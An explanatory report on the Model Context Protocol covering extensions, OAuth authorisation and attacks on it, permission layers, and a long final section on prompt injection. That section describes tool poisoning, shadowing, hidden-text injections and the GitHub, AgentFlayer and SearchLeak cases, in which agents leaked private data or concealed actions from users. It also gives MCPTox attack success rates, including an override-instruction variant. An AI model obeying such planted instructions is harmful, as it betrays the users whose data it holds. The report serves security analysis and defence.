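MCP Apps, the protocol's first official extension, lets a tool display an interactive page inside the conversation. The project launched it in January 2026, building on OpenAI's kit for ChatGPT apps and on an independent project called MCP-UI (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, a contract tool could show the document with important clauses highlighted, and the user could click to approve or flag each one instead of typing a message about it.

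A tool that uses MCP Apps includes a page's address in its description. The host fetches the page from the server and displays it in a sandboxed iframe, a frame that embeds one web page in another and restricts what the embedded page can do. The frame limits the page's access to the rest of the assistant's interface. It also blocks outside scripts and images by default, so a developer has to list any external sources the page needs or include everything in the page itself, as Model Context Protocol's *Getting started guide for building interactive UI applications with MCP Apps* explains.

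The page communicates with the host through JSON-RPC messages, which the host can record. The page can request tool calls, send follow-up messages in the conversation and add text to the model's context. Hosts can require the user's approval before a page calls a tool, but the launch post describes this as optional. The sandbox protects the assistant's interface from the page's code, but it doesn't protect the model from text the page is allowed to add to the context.

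Extensions also make the count of 110 implementations less reliable, because assistants vary in their support for Tasks and MCP Apps. A developer who relies on an interactive page may still need a plain-text version for assistants that can't display it.

### What MCP is phasing out

The July revision deprecated three older features, which means that they still work but developers should not use them in new software.

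| Feature | What it let a server do | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Find out which folders or files the host wanted it to use | Tool inputs, resource addresses or server settings |
| Sampling | Have the host run its language model and return the output | A direct connection to a model provider |
| Logging | Send diagnostic messages to the client | The program's error output, or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data |

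The end of Sampling will affect developers most. With Sampling, a server that summarised legal documents could use the model the user's assistant already used, so its developer didn't need a contract with a model provider. *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article from the Italian consultancy noze, notes that the developer will now have to arrange and pay for access to a model. The developer will also choose the provider, so a user's legal documents may go to a company the user didn't select.

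The Agentic AI Foundation expects that most servers that only look things up will need modest changes to move to the July revision, while servers that depend on sessions, Roots or long-running work may need a broader redesign.

### The problem of too many tools

A host normally puts the description of every available tool into the context before the user asks anything. If a server offers 100 tools and each description takes up 300 tokens, the list occupies 30,000 tokens, which is nearly a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's context and almost four times what the first GPT-4 could hold. Five such servers would take up 150,000 tokens, mostly with descriptions of tools that are irrelevant to the user's request.

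Caching reduces some of this overhead. The client can avoid fetching the list of tools again, and a model provider can reuse some of its earlier computation if the tools always appear in the same order. But the tool descriptions still take up space that the model could use for the user's documents.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, that tool selection also tends to get worse as the list of tools grows. They don't give any measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear. A model might, for example, struggle to choose between `search`, `search_files`, `find_document` and `query_library`.

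Under the proposed solution, progressive discovery, a server would first offer a small set of tools and reveal others as the conversation became more specific. An accounting server might begin with a general tool for finding functions, and show its 15 payroll tools only after the user mentioned salaries. This would save space but add a step in which the model could fail to find the tool it needs.

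The July revision ruled out one simple way to reveal tools gradually. Previously, a database server could start with a single tool called `connect_database` and add its query tools to the list after the model had called that tool. Servers may no longer change the list as a side effect of a call, because clients need to cache it, so the database server now has to list all of its tools from the start. Progressive discovery will have to reveal tools gradually without making the cached lists unreliable again, and the maintainers' plans include how it will interact with caching.

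Hosts can already show the model only some of the tools they have received, without a new version of MCP, because the protocol lets them decide what goes into the model's context.

### How widely people use MCP, and what comes next

Most adoption figures for MCP count downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programmers use to build clients and servers. In July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#). The TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year.

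The growth in SDK downloads suggests that developers are building more with MCP, but it doesn't show how many people use what they build. A team's automated tests may download an SDK every time they run, so one small project can account for thousands of downloads. A person who connects Gmail to Claude, however, downloads no SDK at all.

Anthropic also lists more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and reports that "millions of people" use them every day. The second figure is closer to a count of users, although the company doesn't define what counts as use or show how it is spread across the servers. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries each month on Honeycomb, a service for monitoring computer systems, according to the company's director of AI strategy. Honeycomb's customers are mostly technical, so the share is probably higher there than at an ordinary business.

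The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project updated on 16 November 2026. The project had previously aimed for December 2026. It now plans a release every six months, which puts the one after that in September 2027, but it describes the roadmap as its current thinking, not a firm commitment.

Besides progressive discovery, the maintainers want servers to be able to notify a client when work has finished, so that the client doesn't have to keep checking. They also plan to use HTTP messages for local servers, because SDK developers currently maintain two systems for carrying the same requests. Another proposal would simplify tool results. A server can currently return a result both as text and as structured data, and its developer can't tell which form a host will give to the model.

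Roots, Sampling and Logging will remain in the March release because the project guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The project could first remove them in the September 2027 release.

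## Who decides what a connected assistant may do?

Even when an MCP request is correctly formatted, a company's document drive has to check whose files the assistant may read before returning one. When a user clicks "connect" beside a service in ChatGPT or Claude, the assistant usually gets permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

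Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the OAuth procedure for servers that a client contacts over HTTP. A local server that uses stdio takes its credentials, such as a key the user saved, from the computer it runs on. If a server requires no credentials, anyone who can reach it can call its tools.

### What happens after the user clicks "connect"

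Suppose Lina connects an assistant to the drive she uses at work. OAuth uses an authorisation server, which checks who she is and issues access tokens. The company that provides the drive may run this server itself or use another company's.

1. The assistant's client sends the drive's MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses with error 401 and gives the address of a document about itself. It may also name the scopes the client needs, such as `files:read`.
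2. That document names the authorisation server. The client downloads the authorisation server's description, which lists its web addresses and security features.
3. The client generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret. It then computes a hash of the verifier, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original.
4. The client opens Lina's browser at the authorisation server. The link contains the client's identifier, the hash, the scopes and the address of the drive's MCP server.
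5. Lina logs in, sees which program wants access, and approves.
6. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with an authorisation code.
7. The client sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorisation server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash in the link. If they match, it issues an access token.
8. The client repeats its original request with the token, and includes the token in every later request.

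The hash and verifier are part of Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The authorisation code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it, but that program can't exchange the code for a token without the verifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

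The link also names the drive's MCP server so that the token will work only there. Without this limit, a malicious calendar server could take the token it received from Lina's client and use it at the drive, if both services trusted the same authorisation server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, considers the parameter that names the server the most important one in the request. The limit works only if the drive's server rejects tokens issued for other services, which MCP requires, and the authorisation server supports the parameter, which MCP can't guarantee.

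Scopes are less tightly controlled. If the first refusal doesn't name any, the client requests every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose client can't judge which of a service's scopes it needs, so the user should decide on the consent page. The same guide warns that a stolen token does more damage when its scopes are broad, and that people abandon consent pages with long lists. Listing only the basic scopes reduces both risks, but that is up to the server's developer.

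### How an attacker can mix up two authorisation servers

An assistant with 20 connections may deal with almost as many authorisation servers, and one of them could belong to an attacker. Suppose Lina connects a recipe service whose authorisation server is malicious.

1. Her client notes that it is waiting for a response from the recipe service's authorisation server, and opens her browser there.
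2. The malicious server redirects the browser to the drive's genuine authorisation server. It copies the client's identifier and hash into the new link, but requests access to the drive.
3. Lina was expecting a consent page, and this one is genuine and names her assistant. She approves it without noticing that it is for the drive.
4. The drive's authorisation server sends a code to her client.
5. The client still believes that it is dealing with the recipe service, so it sends the code and the verifier to the malicious server.
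6. The attacker exchanges them for a token that opens Lina's files.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client gives the attacker the verifier. Naming the intended service doesn't help either, because the attacker can change the name during the redirect.

The July 2026 revision of MCP adds a check between steps 4 and 5. An authorisation server should now include its own address, called `iss` for "issuer", when it returns a code. The client must compare that address with the one it recorded in step 1. Here they differ, so the client discards the response and the attacker never receives the code. The two addresses must match exactly, including any slash at the end.

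The revision requires clients to make the comparison but only recommends that authorisation servers send `iss`. If the drive's authorisation server omits it, the client may have nothing to compare, in which case the attack still works. The Model Context Protocol project expects to make `iss` compulsory in a later revision.

### How an authorisation server recognises a new assistant

In step 4 the client needed an identifier that the authorisation server would accept. Large companies can arrange one in advance, but MCP is meant to let any assistant connect to any service. Earlier versions of MCP relied on dynamic client registration, in which the client sent its name and return address to the authorisation server, and the server stored them and issued an identifier. A popular service could end up storing a record for every short-lived agent that had ever contacted it.

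Registration by strangers also made a confused-deputy attack possible. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for another company's service and use one fixed identifier there for all their users. Once Lina has approved that identifier, the other company's site may save a cookie in her browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can register a new client with the go-between, using the attacker's own return address, and send Lina a link. If she clicks it, the cookie lets the request through without a consent page, and the attacker receives a code for the go-between that gives access to her account. To prevent this, the go-between has to get Lina's consent for each new client before it contacts the other company.

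MCP now prefers client ID metadata documents. The assistant's developer publishes a short file, and the file's web address serves as the client's identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives an example, shortened here:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "client_name": "Example MCP Client",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
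}
```

The authorisation server downloads the file and checks that `client_id` matches the file's address. It also checks that the return address in the request is on the list. Neither side has to set anything up beforehand, and only someone who controls `app.example.com` can publish a file there.

Dynamic registration still works, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists it as deprecated. Its replacement is only a draft standard. Parecki and Smith published the second revision, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), in July, but MCP's specification still refers to the original draft.

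The file can't identify programs on the user's own computer. A desktop assistant usually receives its code at a "localhost" address, which points to the same machine. Malware on Lina's laptop could give the genuine assistant's file as its identifier and wait for the code at a localhost address. Lina would then see the genuine assistant's name on the consent page. Authorisation servers must show her the return address, but "localhost" would also appear for the real assistant, so her best clue is that she didn't click "connect".

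### When the employer decides for the user

A new employee might have to repeat this procedure for a dozen services, and could connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, the employer decides which services to connect. It does this through its identity provider, the system employees use to log in at work.

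Lina logs in to the assistant with her work identity. The client then asks the identity provider for an ID-JAG, a signed statement it can use to get access to the drive. The identity provider checks her groups and role against the company's rules. If the provider issues the statement, the client exchanges it for an access token at the drive's authorisation server. Lina does not see a consent page for the drive.

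Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that when a company revokes an employee's access, the change takes effect immediately in every client. The flow it describes does not guarantee this, because once the client has an access token, it calls the drive's server without going back to the identity provider. Unless the server makes some further check, a dismissed employee's token would work until it expired, so short-lived tokens are important.

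Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. Asana, Figma and several other services also support it. The extension works only where the identity provider, the assistant and the service's authorisation server all implement it, so many employees will still click through consent pages one service at a time.

### Why a plugin can read a file but not delete it

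A token is only one of the limits on an assistant. In a managed workspace, an action succeeds only if it passes every layer of permission:

allowed actions = account rights ∩ granted scopes ∩ workspace and role settings ∩ action settings

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", so each extra layer can only remove permissions. Some of the remaining actions also need a person's approval each time.

Suppose Lina's employer wants ChatGPT to read contracts in the drive but never delete them.

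| Layer | Who enforces it | Read a contract | Delete a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina's own account | Drive | Yes | Yes |
| Scope `files:read` | Drive's MCP server | Yes | No |
| Plugin enabled for Lina's role | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Action settings | ChatGPT | Yes | No |
| Approval | Lina | Not required | Never requested |

If an administrator enables deletion in ChatGPT by mistake, the token still blocks it. The drive's server rejects the deletion request with error 403 and names the missing scope. The client can then start what MCP calls step-up authorisation, in which it sends Lina back to the consent page to request `files:delete` as well as `files:read`. If she approves, the new token will permit deletion, but the drive will still refuse to delete a colleague's file that Lina can only view.

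The scope is the stronger protection because the drive service enforces it, even if ChatGPT malfunctions or someone steals the token. Action settings are useful when scopes are too coarse, for example when a service has one `files:write` scope for both editing and deleting, but they only control what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that changing an app's permission doesn't revoke access the user has already granted at the other service.

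The formula also covers only one action at a time, so an assistant allowed to both read a salary file and send email can still leak everyone's pay.

### Who controls the settings

Since 8 October 2026, owners and administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces with role-based access control have been able to set plugin access by role. For each plugin, they choose a workspace default of Available, Install or Disabled, which a custom role can inherit or override. For example, an employer could disable the drive plugin for everyone except the legal department. A week later, OpenAI let administrators change up to 25 plugins at once, after reviewing what each one depends on.

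OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that ChatGPT checks access to a plugin and to its apps separately, so an installed plugin may still do nothing useful. Plugins also inherit the action settings of the apps they require. The message "Disabled by admin" can refer to the workspace, the role or an app inside the plugin, so employees who see it can't tell which setting to ask about. Apps are on by default on the cheaper Business plan.

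Slack is stricter by default. Its assistant, Slackbot, can also call outside MCP servers, but Slack describes three steps that must come first. The developer lists the server's address in a Slack app. A workspace administrator then approves the app after seeing which domains it will contact, and must approve it again if the developer adds a server on another domain. Finally, each user connects an account. At first, Slack enabled only tools that read data, and it plans to require confirmation for every write or deletion.

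Slack also claims that every call runs as the authenticated Slack user, with only that person's permissions. But one of its three login methods uses a single token for the whole workspace and doesn't identify individual users. Slack recommends this method only for internal use and testing. A company that used it for real work would lose the per-user limits.

In ChatGPT, an assistant can now change some of these settings itself. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) describes a plugin that lets administrators add people to groups and control access to features and models by role, from a conversation. The plugin can also run unattended, so an administrator might have it approve requests for a feature when they meet preset criteria and send the rest to a person.

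OpenAI says that the plugin works within the user's existing role and that administrators can review changes with a broader impact before they take effect. The role limit keeps Lina from using the plugin to promote herself, but it does little to contain a mistake in a workspace owner's conversation, because an owner's role covers most of the workspace's configuration. Automatic approvals are hard to manipulate if they depend on an employee's department, but applicants can influence them if they depend on the employee's written reason.

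The Admin plugin changes the workspace and role settings in the formula. It doesn't change the scopes in existing tokens or Lina's rights at the drive. A company that wants to be sure no assistant can delete its contracts should set that limit at the drive, where the Admin plugin can't change it.

### Does a stateless protocol weaken security?

Since the July revision, servers have relied on handles, such as a shopping basket's identifier, instead of sessions. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this shifts enforcement from the protocol to individual developers. He also argues that anyone who can read a conversation can obtain a handle, and anyone who can insert text into it can plant one.

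He is right about the exposure. The client's software used to keep the session identifier in a request header, which the model had no need to see. The model does see a handle, so a hidden instruction could tell it to copy the handle into a message.

MCP's security guide forbids servers from treating possession of such a handle as proof of identity, so Kale overstates its role when he calls it "a valid credential". The guide recommends that servers store each item under both the user's identity and the handle, and take the identity from the verified access token.

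Suppose Lina is user 17 and her basket has the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`. The server stores it under `17:bsk_a1b2c3`. If user 42 steals the handle and sends it with his own token, the server looks up `42:bsk_a1b2c3` and finds nothing. If the key didn't include the user's identity, the server would return Lina's basket. The same check protects Lina if user 42 tricks her assistant into using the handle of his basket, because the server looks for that basket under her identity and finds nothing.

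Sessions needed similar care, and the guide for earlier versions of MCP had a section on session hijacking. The new design still leaves more to developers, because every tool that accepts a handle has to make the check, and a developer who forgets it in one tool may not notice. The guide only recommends binding handles to users, and a server that skips authorisation, as MCP allows, has no verified user to bind them to. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in April 2026, but that count doesn't show how many store users' data behind unprotected handles.

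Binding doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem, because a hidden instruction could still make Lina's own assistant empty her own basket.

### When nobody is there to click "approve"

Lina consents once, when she connects the drive, but her agent may then make hundreds of calls, many of which she did not foresee. Suppose she schedules it to tidy her folders at 3 a.m., and her access token has expired by then. The client may have a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. But when the agent tries to delete a duplicate file, it needs another scope, and the authorisation server requires Lina, who is asleep, to approve it in a browser.

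The task has to stop unless Lina had already given permission to delete, so people who want reliable overnight work have a reason to grant too much. Permissions also tend to accumulate. Under MCP, a client that requests another scope should also request all the earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that companies have run background jobs with delegated access for years, and that none of the revision's authorisation changes introduces a new concept. That is true of the mechanisms, but a programmer decides in advance what a nightly backup will do, whereas an agent decides as it goes. Dissanayaka's objection is more convincing here. OAuth can confirm that Lina granted a permission, but not that she would want the agent to use it now.

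MCP doesn't yet have a standard way to give a sub-agent less authority than its parent agent. If Lina's agent can read files, edit them and send email, a sub-agent it starts to summarise one contract should need only read access.

The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap (2026) proposes addressing these gaps with existing standards. With workload identity, the cloud platform that runs an agent issues a signed statement of the agent's identity. The agent can log in with that statement, so nobody has to paste a long-lasting key into its settings.

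With token exchange, a program trades one token for another. The main agent could get its sub-agent a token that expires in ten minutes and allows only reading. The new token can also name both Lina and the agent acting for her, which would help an administrator work out later who did what.

Ordinary access tokens work for anyone who holds them. The project plans to adopt DPoP, a method in which the client signs every request with a private key. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key. But if an attacker takes control of the agent, the agent will sign the attacker's requests too.

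In November the working group for agent identity was still forming. Even with all three methods in place, somebody has to decide how much access a sub-agent needs. If the main agent decides, a hidden instruction in the contract could cause it to request more than the sub-agent needs, up to the limit of what Lina granted.

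## How can text the assistant reads take control of it?

An attacker can influence Lina's assistant without her password, because much of the text it reads comes from other people. In one morning it may open a supplier's contract, a stranger's email and a public web page, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

### Routes into the context

| Route | Who can write the text | When it enters the context |
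|---|---|---|
| Document | Anyone who can share a file with the user | When the assistant opens or searches it |
| Message | Anyone who knows the user's address or number | When the assistant reads an inbox or notification |
| Web page | The site's owner, and often people who post comments | When the assistant browses |
| Other tool results | Anyone who can add data to the connected service | After a tool call |
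| Tool description | The developer of the MCP server | Usually before the user's first request |

Attackers can hide text that the model will read but people won't see. A sentence in tiny white letters looks like blank space on a white page, but software that extracts the text usually discards its colour and size, so the model receives an ordinary sentence. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor hid instructions this way in an online guide for programmers. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious website in its browser.

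A message can arrive without any action by the recipient. In June 2026 SafeBreach Labs demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini that began with a normal-looking WhatsApp message. According to Harvey (2026), in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, Gemini read the notification on an Android phone, followed the instructions in it and sent out the user's data.

Tool descriptions stay in the context whether or not the model ever calls the tool, and users rarely see them in full.

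### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction can steal data only if the assistant can access something valuable and send it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. This kind of theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three.

An assistant can send data out in less obvious ways than email. It can put stolen data into a web address, such as `https://attacker.example/salary-52000`, and request that address. The attacker's server log then contains the salary, even if the server returns nothing useful. Loading an image from such an address has the same effect, and so does a user clicking a link to it.

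Suppose Lina installs three plugins, each of which passes her employer's review.

| Plugin | Why the employer approves it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Company drive, read-only | It cannot change or send files | Private data |
| Web reader | It has no access to company accounts | Untrusted content |
| Slack, limited to one private channel | Only colleagues can read its posts | A way out |

1. Lina asks the assistant to compare a supplier's published prices with her contract and post a summary in the channel.
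2. The assistant opens the supplier's web page, where an attacker has planted a hidden instruction.
3. The model follows it and generates a search for salary files. The drive returns one, because Lina has permission to read it.
4. The model adds a link to its Slack post and puts some of the salaries in the link's address.
5. Slack requests the linked page so that it can show a preview. The attacker's server records the address, including the salaries.

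Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a leak through link previews in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic had published and no longer maintains. The leak exposes data from a private channel without any outsider gaining access to the channel. Turning off previews would stop it, but an employer would first have to realise that previews can leak data.

Reviewing plugins one at a time misses such combinations, and there are soon too many combinations to review by hand. *n* plugins form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten plugins form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Lina's leak needed three plugins, and ten plugins form 120 groups of three.

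An employer can simplify the job by labelling each plugin with the part of the trifecta it adds. If four of the ten plugins reach private data, three read untrusted content and three can send something out, then 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations complete the trifecta. Removing one of the plugins that can send something out still leaves 24. To eliminate them all, the employer has to remove every plugin in one group or prevent the assistant from using all three groups together.

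A mailbox plugin can provide all three parts of the trifecta by itself, because it may have access to private mail, receive mail from strangers and send replies. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward password-reset messages and delete the originals.

Willison lists attacks on more than a dozen products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Claude's iPhone app. He notes that the companies usually fixed the flaws quickly by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. That worked for products that one company controlled, but it is much harder when a user combines plugins from several companies, because none of them knows what the others' plugins can send out.

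He concludes that these users should avoid the combination completely. This would prevent the theft, but it would rule out many of the tasks people connect an assistant for, such as finding a contract and emailing it to someone outside the company.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An instruction to delete a folder or approve an invoice can work without access to private data or a way to send data out. Willison treats this as a separate danger, which arises whenever an assistant can both read untrusted text and act on the user's behalf.

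### Tool poisoning and interference between servers

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published two experiments with Cursor, a coding assistant that can connect to MCP servers. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that put instructions in a tool's description.

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers. In its description, they instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer and copy their contents into an extra input presented as a note. One file listed the user's other MCP servers, and such files often hold credentials for those servers. The other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. The researchers also instructed the model to hide the copying from the user and talk about arithmetic.

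When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server. Cursor asked for approval first, but the request didn't show the full input, so the user approved what looked like an addition.

The second experiment used a trusted mail server and a malicious server that again offered a tool for adding numbers. This time the tool's description claimed that a technical problem required all email to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, the agent put the attacker's address in the recipient field, even though it never called the addition tool.

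Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The malicious server can't read the mail server's messages, but the model reads both servers' tool descriptions in the same context, so the malicious description can change how the model uses the mail tool. A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an untrusted server could extract a user's message history through a trusted WhatsApp server. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the agent had access to the decrypted messages.

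A poisoned description can also include instructions that take effect only when certain text appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool whose description instructs the model to forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could make the tool less noticeable by choosing a more selective trigger, such as text that looks like an API key (a password that programs use), so that it acts only when a conversation contains something worth stealing.

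Invariant Labs blames MCP for placing too much trust in tool descriptions. Its criticism of the clients is fair, because they could show users the whole description and every input. Changing the protocol would achieve less, because the model needs the descriptions to use the tools and a malicious developer won't label the harmful sentences. A description can also change after the user has approved it, which the next section covers.

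### The GitHub demonstration

The next month, Invariant Labs attacked an agent without using a malicious tool. Programmers store and discuss code on GitHub, where they keep each project in a public or private repository. Anyone can usually post a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, then connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server.

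1. Acting as the attacker, the researchers posted an issue on the public repository with instructions for an agent.
2. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude read the issue and then used the owner's access to read the private repositories.
4. It put what it found into a proposed change to the Pac-Man game, which anyone could read.

The leak included the name of a private project, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. One MCP server supplied all three parts of the trifecta, and its code worked as designed.

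Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) says that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions.

GitHub could not solve the problem by fixing a bug in its server. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and adding a rule that limits it to one repository per session. Once the agent had opened the Pac-Man repository, the rule would have blocked every call to a private repository. A programmer who needs to copy a function from one project to another would have to work around the rule.

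Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it benefits when customers believe the model's training won't protect them. Its demonstration still supports the narrower claim that a recent model, Claude 4 Opus, could follow an instruction in a bug report.

### The ChatGPT Connectors case

Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar attack, *AgentFlayer*, on ChatGPT's Connectors feature in August 2025. The attacker needed only a document with about 300 words of hidden white text in the smallest font size. TechSpot reports that the text contained instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's Google Drive for API keys, add them to a web address and contact an outside server.

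Zenity called this a "0click" attack, and press accounts differ on what the victim had to do. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, sharing the document with the victim was enough. Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* describes the attacker waiting for the victim to upload the document to ChatGPT. TechSpot reported that the keys leaked the next time the victim used ChatGPT with Connectors enabled.

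In all three accounts, the victim doesn't have to click a suspicious link. But ChatGPT has to read the document, so a file left unread in a drive does no harm. The attack is more serious when the attacker shares the file with the victim, because ChatGPT might find it while searching for an answer to an unrelated question.

Read-only access would not have prevented the theft, because the attack never changed a file in Google Drive. It sent the keys out through a web request that the drive's permissions didn't cover.

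### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, a tool that finds information in a company's mail, calendars and files. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could send data to an attacker. The attack combined three flaws, which share the catalogue number CVE-2026-42824.

Links to a search page often contain the search terms so that the page can run the search immediately. The first flaw was that Copilot treated those terms as instructions, so an attacker could use a link to make it find an email and put the email's title into the address of an image.

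The second depended on timing. Microsoft's software converted Copilot's answer into harmless text only after Copilot finished it, but the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still generating it. The browser tried to load the image as soon as its address appeared, so it had already sent the request when the conversion took place.

The browser would still have refused to load an image from the attacker's website, because Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and that was the third flaw. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given web address, and it fetches that picture to do so. The attacker's instructions gave Bing an address on the attacker's server that ended in the email's title. When Bing requested that address, the title appeared in the server's log.

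The published example stole only a title, but titles can contain login codes. Varonis says the same method could reach anything the victim had access to in Copilot, including files and meeting notes.

SearchLeak is harder to stop by teaching a model to distrust data, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request. Labelling emails and documents as data would not have marked it. But the attack required all three flaws, and ordinary programming could fix them. Varonis recommends making the output safe before the browser displays it, and checking whether any approved site will fetch an address that a stranger supplies. Link previews in Slack can let data out in the same way.

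Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It rated the flaw "critical" but gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Demonstrations and real victims

The victim in the GitHub case was an account that the researchers had created, and the Connectors attack was a proof of concept. SearchLeak affected a product that companies were using, and Microsoft confirmed the flaw by fixing it, but according to The Hacker News, Varonis presented a proof of concept, not an attack it had observed. These cases show that the attacks were possible, but not how many people lost data.

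Incident databases can blur the difference between demonstrated attacks and actual harm. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an AI-generated entry, describes ChatGPT as a system whose use "was exploited to cause harm", but attributes the attack to security researchers who demonstrated it. A tally of harmful incidents that includes such entries will therefore include some research demonstrations.

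*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, of which 5.5%, or about 100, showed signs of tool poisoning. Because people had published these servers, the finding is closer to real use than a demonstration, but a suspicious description doesn't prove that anyone installed the server or lost data through it.

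Victims may also not notice the attack. In the email-redirection experiment, Cursor's visible record mentioned only the trusted mail tool, and the wrong address appeared only in the details of the call. A company may have few reports of such attacks because few happened or because nobody checked those details.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

To measure how often tool poisoning succeeds, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They used language models to write many of the attacks and then checked them by hand. Each case paired a harmless user request with a poisoned tool added to the server's genuine tools.

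An attack counted as successful if the model generated a call to a genuine tool that carried out the harmful action. The researchers tested 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with its reasoning mode switched on or off. In reasoning mode, a model generates intermediate steps before it answers.

| Type of attack | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The user requests the poisoned tool | A tool for telling the time demands a private file first | 36.7% |
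| The user requests something else | A supposed security tool demands a private file before any file operation | 26.7% |
| The description changes an input | An unrelated tool redirects an email | 46.7% |

Changing an input may work best because the model still calls the tool that the user's request requires, and only one detail is wrong.

Across all settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and a medium-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning switched off had the lowest, 5.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

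Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The effect of reasoning supports this, since switching it on raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model and also raised it for the three larger versions. Size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version had a success rate of 27.1%, lower than that of the 8-billion one. Some weak models may also have low rates because they fail to connect the description with the user's request, but this offers little protection once a company replaces them with better models.

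The wording of an attack mattered too. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks that changed an input succeeded 47.7% of the time in their basic form. The rate was 6.4% when the researchers marked the instruction as important, and 53.7% when they told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A single success rate for a model therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers wrote.

Attack instructions written for tool results rarely worked when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. Only 0.1% of those taken from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning on. The researchers suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many and has to specify when its instruction applies. A model that resists attacks through one route may therefore still be vulnerable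 through another.

MCPTox could overstate the danger in finished products, because it recorded the model's first tool calls without an approval request or any other check by a host. It could also understate the danger, because the researchers didn't adapt their attacks to particular defences, as a determined attacker would, and counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't apply directly to the models people use in late 2026.

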